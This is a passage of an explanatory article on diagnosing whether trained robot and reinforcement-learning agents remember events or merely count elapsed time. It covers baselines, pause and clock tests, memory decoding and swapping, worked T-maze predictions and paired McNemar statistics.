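| 5 | about 100% | 27% |

The average for the redesign is about 37%, so a score of 90% would be good evidence of counting, but 40% would be very weak evidence. Making green lights rarer would lower the time-only score further but lengthen episodes. With a fair coin, the robot already needs twice as many slots as placements, or about 1,400 steps for five placements.

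Training the policy may again be difficult. When Zhang and An added artificial pauses to their training data, the policy stopped relying on elapsed time but largely lost the ability to count. Decoys performed in real demonstrations would at least give the policy accurate images to learn from, but it might still need more than the 100 demonstrations that RoboMME provides for each task.

Asking the robot for the count at the end would lower the score of a policy that only tracks time to 20%. Each episode would have eight slots, with one to five real placements in random slots, and the robot would then press one of five numbered buttons. Every count would be equally likely and every episode equally long, so elapsed time would not help it choose. But the robot would be reporting the count instead of using it to decide when to stop, and a policy could learn either skill without the other.

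## How can one tell whether a trained agent is counting time?

There are several ways to test whether an agent already trained on a regular schedule is counting time, when redesigning the task would no longer help. The easiest tests only require training other agents for comparison. Others require control over the environment, and the most informative ones require access to the agent's memory.

### Train an agent that sees only the time

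The time-only agent, which receives only the current observation and the step number, should have the same learning algorithm and amount of training as the agent under test, and a network of about the same size. If it scores about as well, the task can't show whether the other agent remembers events or counts time, because either method would produce a similar score. If the time-only agent scores much lower, the task may require memory, or the time-only agent may have trained badly.

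An even simpler baseline receives no observations at all. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, controlled five simulated robots this way. The target position of joint i follows a wave,

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where an optimiser chooses the amplitude aᵢ, the phase shift φᵢ and the offset bᵢ. The phase θᵢ advances at one of two speeds, depending on the half of the cycle. These targets don't depend on what the robot senses, so a computer could work out all of them before the robot starts. (A standard low-level controller then converts them into forces at the joints.)

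With about a dozen parameters, the oscillators scored 356 on the Swimmer task, compared with 334 for PPO and 240 for soft actor-critic (SAC). A Swimmer score of 350 is therefore no evidence that an agent responds to the position of its body. On Half-Cheetah, the oscillators scored 2,400, above PPO's 1,770 but far below SAC's 10,538. A Half-Cheetah score of 10,000 is better evidence of such a response, although a more complicated fixed movement might also reach it.

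These are locomotion tasks, not memory tasks, and a fixed rhythm is a legitimate way to walk. It can also be more robust. On a real four-legged robot, the oscillators averaged 0.36 metres per second and SAC 0.04, although SAC had been faster in simulation. But random pushes lowered the oscillators' scores in simulation, because a policy that ignores its sensors can't correct for a push.

### Compare agents with and without memory

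*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* calls a task memory improvable if agents with more information about the environment's state outperform agents with less, all else being roughly equal. Its benchmark, POBAX, uses the score of an agent that sees only the current observation as a floor, and the score of an agent that sees the full state or a complete record of the past as a ceiling. An agent that learns to use memory should score between the two, as three types of memory agent did on the benchmark's tasks.

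This helps identify tasks where memory matters, but an agent can also beat the floor by counting time. One of the POBAX tasks is Battleship, in which the agent fires at a 10 × 10 grid and sees only whether its last shot hit. An agent without memory can't tell where it has already fired, and 100 random shots will cover only about 63% of the cells. An agent that knows the step number can fire at the cells in a fixed order, one per step, and cover the whole grid without remembering any shots. Remembering events still helps, because a hit suggests where the rest of the ship is, but the gap between floor and ceiling includes the gains from both counting and remembering.

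The gain can also be unrelated to hidden information. In two robot-control tasks that hid the robot's velocities, recurrent agents outperformed memoryless agents that could see everything. The number of parallel environments and the network width also affected scores, so the benchmark recommends fixed values of both for each task.

Adding a time-only agent to the comparison shows how much of the gain a clock could provide. In Reveron-Fonseca's ball-finding task, a clock could provide most of it.

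### Change the delay or the pace

The next tests leave the trained agent unchanged and alter the environment. The experimenter keeps the cue the same, changes the delay, and records when the agent acts as well as whether it succeeds. An agent trained with a 10-step delay might face delays of 5, 8, 12 and 20 steps. If it still tries to turn after 10 steps, it is probably counting time to decide when to act.

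In a counting task, the tester should change the pace of the repetitions instead. Suppose a robot has learned to make three repetitions of 140 steps each, 420 steps in total, and then press a button. If each repetition now takes 210 steps, a robot that relies on elapsed time will press the button after about two repetitions. If each takes 105 steps, it will press the button after about four. A robot that counts repetitions will press it after three in both cases.

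Tests should include shorter delays as well as longer ones. An agent may fail at a longer delay because its memory fades, its window is too short, or it encounters positions or step numbers it never saw in training. A shorter delay should cause few of these problems. An agent that fails at both probably depends on the usual timing, although it may be using the time to retrieve a stored cue rather than to replace one.

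### Insert null events

To test an agent with a null event, such as a pause, the experimenter runs each episode three times: without the event, with it visible to memory, and with it hidden. For a recurrent agent, hiding the event means saving the network's state beforehand and restoring it afterwards. If a visible pause makes the agent act too early and a hidden one does no harm, as in Zhang and An's robot experiments, the problem is in what the agent stores.

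That isn't yet evidence that the agent is counting time, because the pause may have pushed a cue out of memory, as it did in RouteStick, where the robot lost much of the video it was supposed to imitate. The type of error helps distinguish the two explanations. Lost information should cause many kinds of mistake, while an agent that overestimates its progress should mostly stop too early.

The experimenter must also check that the event is really null. Zhang and An logged whether any object had moved by more than 1 cm and whether the robot had pressed a button. They also froze timers in the display that would otherwise have kept running during the pause. An agent without memory is a useful control, since a null event should barely affect it. When Zhang and An added pauses to PickXtimes, the memoryless policy π0.5 went from 18 successes to 19.

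Some tasks have no suitable null event. In StopCube, the robot must press a button as a moving cube reaches a target. Pauses cut FrameSamp-Modul's successes from 24 to 2 when the pauses were visible and to 0 when they were hidden. The cube presumably kept moving while the robot stood still, so the pause changed the task.

### Change only the clock

If the agent receives a step number or time stamps, the experimenter can multiply them by a constant and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent then acts early when the clock runs fast and late when it runs slow, that is strong evidence that it uses the clock. A slow or stopped clock is the better control because it avoids giving the agent unfamiliar numbers.

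A negative result is weaker evidence. On BinFill, another RoboMME task that ends with a button press, multiplying all the stamps by 0.5 or 1.5 made no significant difference to the policy. But when Zhang and An advanced the stamps over a pause while hiding its frames, successes fell from 23 to 7. A change of speed and a sudden jump are therefore both worth trying.

A recurrent network may have no separate clock to adjust, but the experimenter can freeze its whole state. *μVLA* (2026) did this, and in another test replaced the state with noise, on a robot task called RememberColor5. The robot sees a coloured cube until step 4, then an empty table, and from step 10 a set of cubes to choose from. Freezing the memory at its first state should preserve the colour but stop any count of steps, so it could help to distinguish remembering from counting. It also prevents every other update, so a failure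 would need further investigation.

### Decode the cue and the time

An experimenter with access to the agent's memory can record the memory's state at every step and train a simple decoder to recover the cue or the elapsed time from it. The experimenter should test the decoder on episodes it wasn't trained on. If the decoder can't recover the cue just before the decision, the agent may be storing the cue somewhere else, such as in its position. Even if the decoder can recover the cue, the agent may not be using it.

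Malegaonkar and colleagues used three controls: a decoder trained on shuffled labels, one given only the current observation, and one applied to an untrained network. In MiniGrid-Memory, the decoder recovered the cue from the untrained network with an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00. This left almost no room to show that training had improved the memory and made one of their predictions untestable.

Units that appear to track time are easy to find, even in an untrained network. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that almost every unit of an untrained recurrent network met their criteria for a time cell. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports that 21.0% of the units in another kind of recurrent agent behaved like time cells and 61.8% like ramps, although training had barely changed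 the network's internal dynamics. Looking only for ramps can also miss an agent that does keep time. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), an LSTM agent learned a timing task, and its activity oscillated at a frequency that matched the target interval.

An agent's mistakes can be more informative than its successes. Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents to judge which of two signals lasted longer. A decoder recovered elapsed time equally well whether the agents judged correctly or not, so errors in how they encoded time don't seem to explain their mistakes. Analyzing only successful episodes would hide such a result and could make an agent's memory look better than it is. In one version of a T-maze task in *ALER* (2026), a decoder identified the required turn with an accuracy of 0.70 over all episodes and 0.87 over successful ones.

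Switching off the units that track time is not a decisive test of whether an agent relies on them. Lin and colleagues found that switching off time cells reduced performance about as much as switching off randomly chosen units. When they held the remaining units at their normal activity, they had to switch off many more units before performance fell. Much of the original drop therefore came from disturbing the rest of the network.

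### Swap memory states between episodes

Swapping memory states between episodes can show whether the agent acts on the information a decoder finds. The experimenter records the memory state partway through an episode with a red cue and inserts it at the same step of an episode with a green one. If the agent then makes the turn that red requires, the turn depends on its memory of the cue. Wang and colleagues used the same method when they swapped their agent's summaries between rooms.

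The donor state should come from the same step as the state it replaces, so that the swap changes the cue but not the time. A second swap, which changes the elapsed time but not what the agent must remember, tests whether the agent relies on time. In a counting task, for example, the experimenter could exchange a state from a fast episode with two repetitions completed at step 280 and a state from a slow episode with two completed at step 420. An agent that counts repetitions should behave as it did before the swap.

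In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), inserting the state of an agent that had already found the solution into a new episode moved the peak of the convergence times from about 250 steps to 50. The donor state contained the solution, but it also came from later in an episode, so either difference could explain the faster convergence. A donor state matched for elapsed time, but from an episode in which the agent had not found the solution, would help to separate these explanations.

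If a swap has no effect, the agent might be using neither the cue nor the clock in that state, or it might have another copy of the information. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* describes a case in which a compressed readout of a GRU's state contained only 1.06 of the two bits the task required, because the rest of the state also carried history. A robot can also store a cue in its own pose, which a swap of its internal memory would not change.

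### What audits of stored history have found

*Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) combined decoding and swapping to audit three released robot policies. Two were versions of Octo, which receives the current and previous camera images, and the third was CronusVLA. The audit used 250 image pairs from recorded robot episodes and measured which actions the policies would choose, without running a robot.

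A decoder could partly recover the previous scene from the smaller Octo's stored history, with an R² of 0.389, where 1 would be perfect. But after Liao and Cao removed everything that the current image could predict, the best R² was 0.019. The corresponding values were 0.362 and 0.015 for the larger Octo, and 0.142 and −0.011 for CronusVLA. Almost all of what the decoder recovered could therefore be predicted from the current image.

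They then replaced the stored history at different layers of the network with the history from another episode. Octo's actions are partly random, so even replacing a history with itself changed the action by about 0.15. They subtracted this amount, and the table gives the remaining change in the smaller Octo's action.

| Layer of the swap | Current image intact | Current image blacked out |
|---|---|---|
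| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses history only as a fallback when it loses the current image. This seems too strong, because early swaps also had a considerable effect with the image intact. The figures better support the claim that Octo relied on history more when the image was missing. CronusVLA relied on history less without the image, with the effect falling from 0.050 to 0.036.

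The audit provides little evidence about time counting, since two consecutive images can't be used to test a long delay. The policies also had little need for memory on these images. An automatic search found something naturally blocking the view in only three of 250 pairs.

Other audits measure success on complete tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), clearing a robot policy's records of an earlier attempt at a shell game left its success rate unchanged at 86.5%, so the policy apparently didn't benefit from them. In another test, reading memory modestly improved results when the view was blacked out. But replacing the stored content didn't affect significantly more outcomes than rearranging it, so the improvement may not have come from remembering the relevant fact.

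Stored content mattered more in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which tested language-model agents that save notes to files. Copies of the same partly completed task continued with the original notes, blank notes, or notes from another task. Blank notes reduced average success by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from another task reduced it by 11.5. The replacement notes were about as long as the originals, so length alone can't explain the drop.

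### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose an agent succeeds in almost every episode of a wide T-maze. It sees a red or green cue at step 0 only, and the junction is 20 steps away. The agent is free to wait. It could be using any of four strategies:

- Counting time: it waits five steps after red and none after green, so it reaches the junction at step 25 or step 20. It makes the turn for red if the step number is 23 or more.
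- Remembering events: it stores the colour for as long as necessary.
- Short-term memory: it sees the last 30 steps, which still include the cue when it turns.
- Position: it follows the left wall after red and the right wall after green.

The table shows the predicted percentage of correct turns if both colours are equally common.

| Test | Counts time | Remembers events | Short-term memory | Stores cue in position |
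|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged maze | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Held still for 100 steps, visible to memory | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Held still for 100 steps, hidden from memory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moved to the centre of the junction at step 28 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Step number raised by 5 halfway along | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory swapped with the other colour's at step 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

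The visible hold and the move to the junction together distinguish all four strategies. An agent that counts time fails both tests, and one that remembers events passes both. An agent that relies on short-term memory fails only the hold, because the cue drops out of its 30-step window. An agent that stores the cue in its position fails only the move. In the move test, the environment takes hold of the agent after ten steps and sets it down in the same place at the same time in every episode, which removes any information in its position or arrival time. The cue is still inside the window, so an agent with short-term memory passes.

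Now suppose the agent makes 99 correct turns out of 100 in the unchanged maze, 51 after a visible hold, 98 after a hidden one and 97 after the move to the junction. The last result suggests short-term memory, although the first three could easily be mistaken for time counting.

Shorter holds can confirm this. With a hold of nine steps, the agent reaches the junction at step 29, when the cue is still just inside the window. One more step puts the cue outside it, so success should drop from about 100% to 50%. A gradual decline would suggest a recurrent memory that fades. The time-counting agent would already fail with a hold of five steps, because after a green cue it would reach the junction at step 25 and turn as if it had seen red.

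Real agents can combine strategies. An agent that follows a wall and also remembers the colour would pass both main tests, since it does not depend on its position. The move itself might also confuse an agent, so as a control, the experimenter should pick the agent up in the same way but put it back beside the wall it was following. If the experimenter can access the agent's memory, the swap can replace the move, because it also distinguishes the two internal memories of the cue from the other two strategies.

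### Statistics for paired episodes

Each condition should use the same episodes, with the same starting positions and random numbers, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The exact McNemar test then considers only the episodes whose outcome changed. If the intervention made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With n changed episodes, of which k went in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is

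p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes from n. (If losses and gains are equal, p is 1.)

When Zhang and An inserted a single pause at step 300 of SwingXtimes, successes fell from 44 to 36 out of 50. Eight episodes changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, so p = 2 × 1/256, or about 0.008. The totals would have been the same if 14 episodes had been lost and 6 gained, but p would have been about 0.12, so the totals alone are not enough to calculate p.

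A large p-value doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent, especially with 50 episodes. Running many tests also makes chance findings more likely. Zhang and An corrected for 42 comparisons with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/42, or about 0.0012. Eleven losses with no gains would meet that requirement, but eight would not.

### Repeated runs, training seeds and predictions

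The McNemar test assumes that an episode's outcome changes only because of the intervention or chance differences that cancel out on average, but simulators and policies can be less repeatable than that. Two of Zhang and An's runs of the same condition differed by 8 out of 50 episodes. If all the changes had been in one direction, the test would have given p = 0.008 even though the condition was the same. Running the unchanged condition several times shows how large such differences can be.

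Testing one trained agent for fifty episodes also can't show what another training run would produce. To draw a conclusion about a training method, the experimenter should train several agents with different random seeds and compare the effect across them. Even if five out of five agents change in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625. With six out of six, p = 0.031. One or two seeds therefore establish little, although the size of the effect also matters.

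Predictions should include a threshold set before the run. For their second training seed, Zhang and An predicted that a fast clock would reduce the policy's successes by at least 10 and that at least 75% of the failures would be early presses. Successes fell from 37 to 27, exactly the minimum drop, and 22 of the 23 failures were early. If they had set the threshold afterward, it would have been tempting to choose one that the result passed more comfortably.

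Fixed predictions are also useful when they fail. Hiding pauses hadn't fully restored the Clock policy on SwingXtimes, and Zhang and An suspected this was because the hidden frames included the arm settling into position. They predicted that showing those frames and hiding the rest of the pause would raise successes to at least 45 out of 50. The policy succeeded only 27 times, compared with 38 when the whole pause was hidden, and 17 of the 23 failures were early presses. The policy may have treated even a few nearly still frames as progress.
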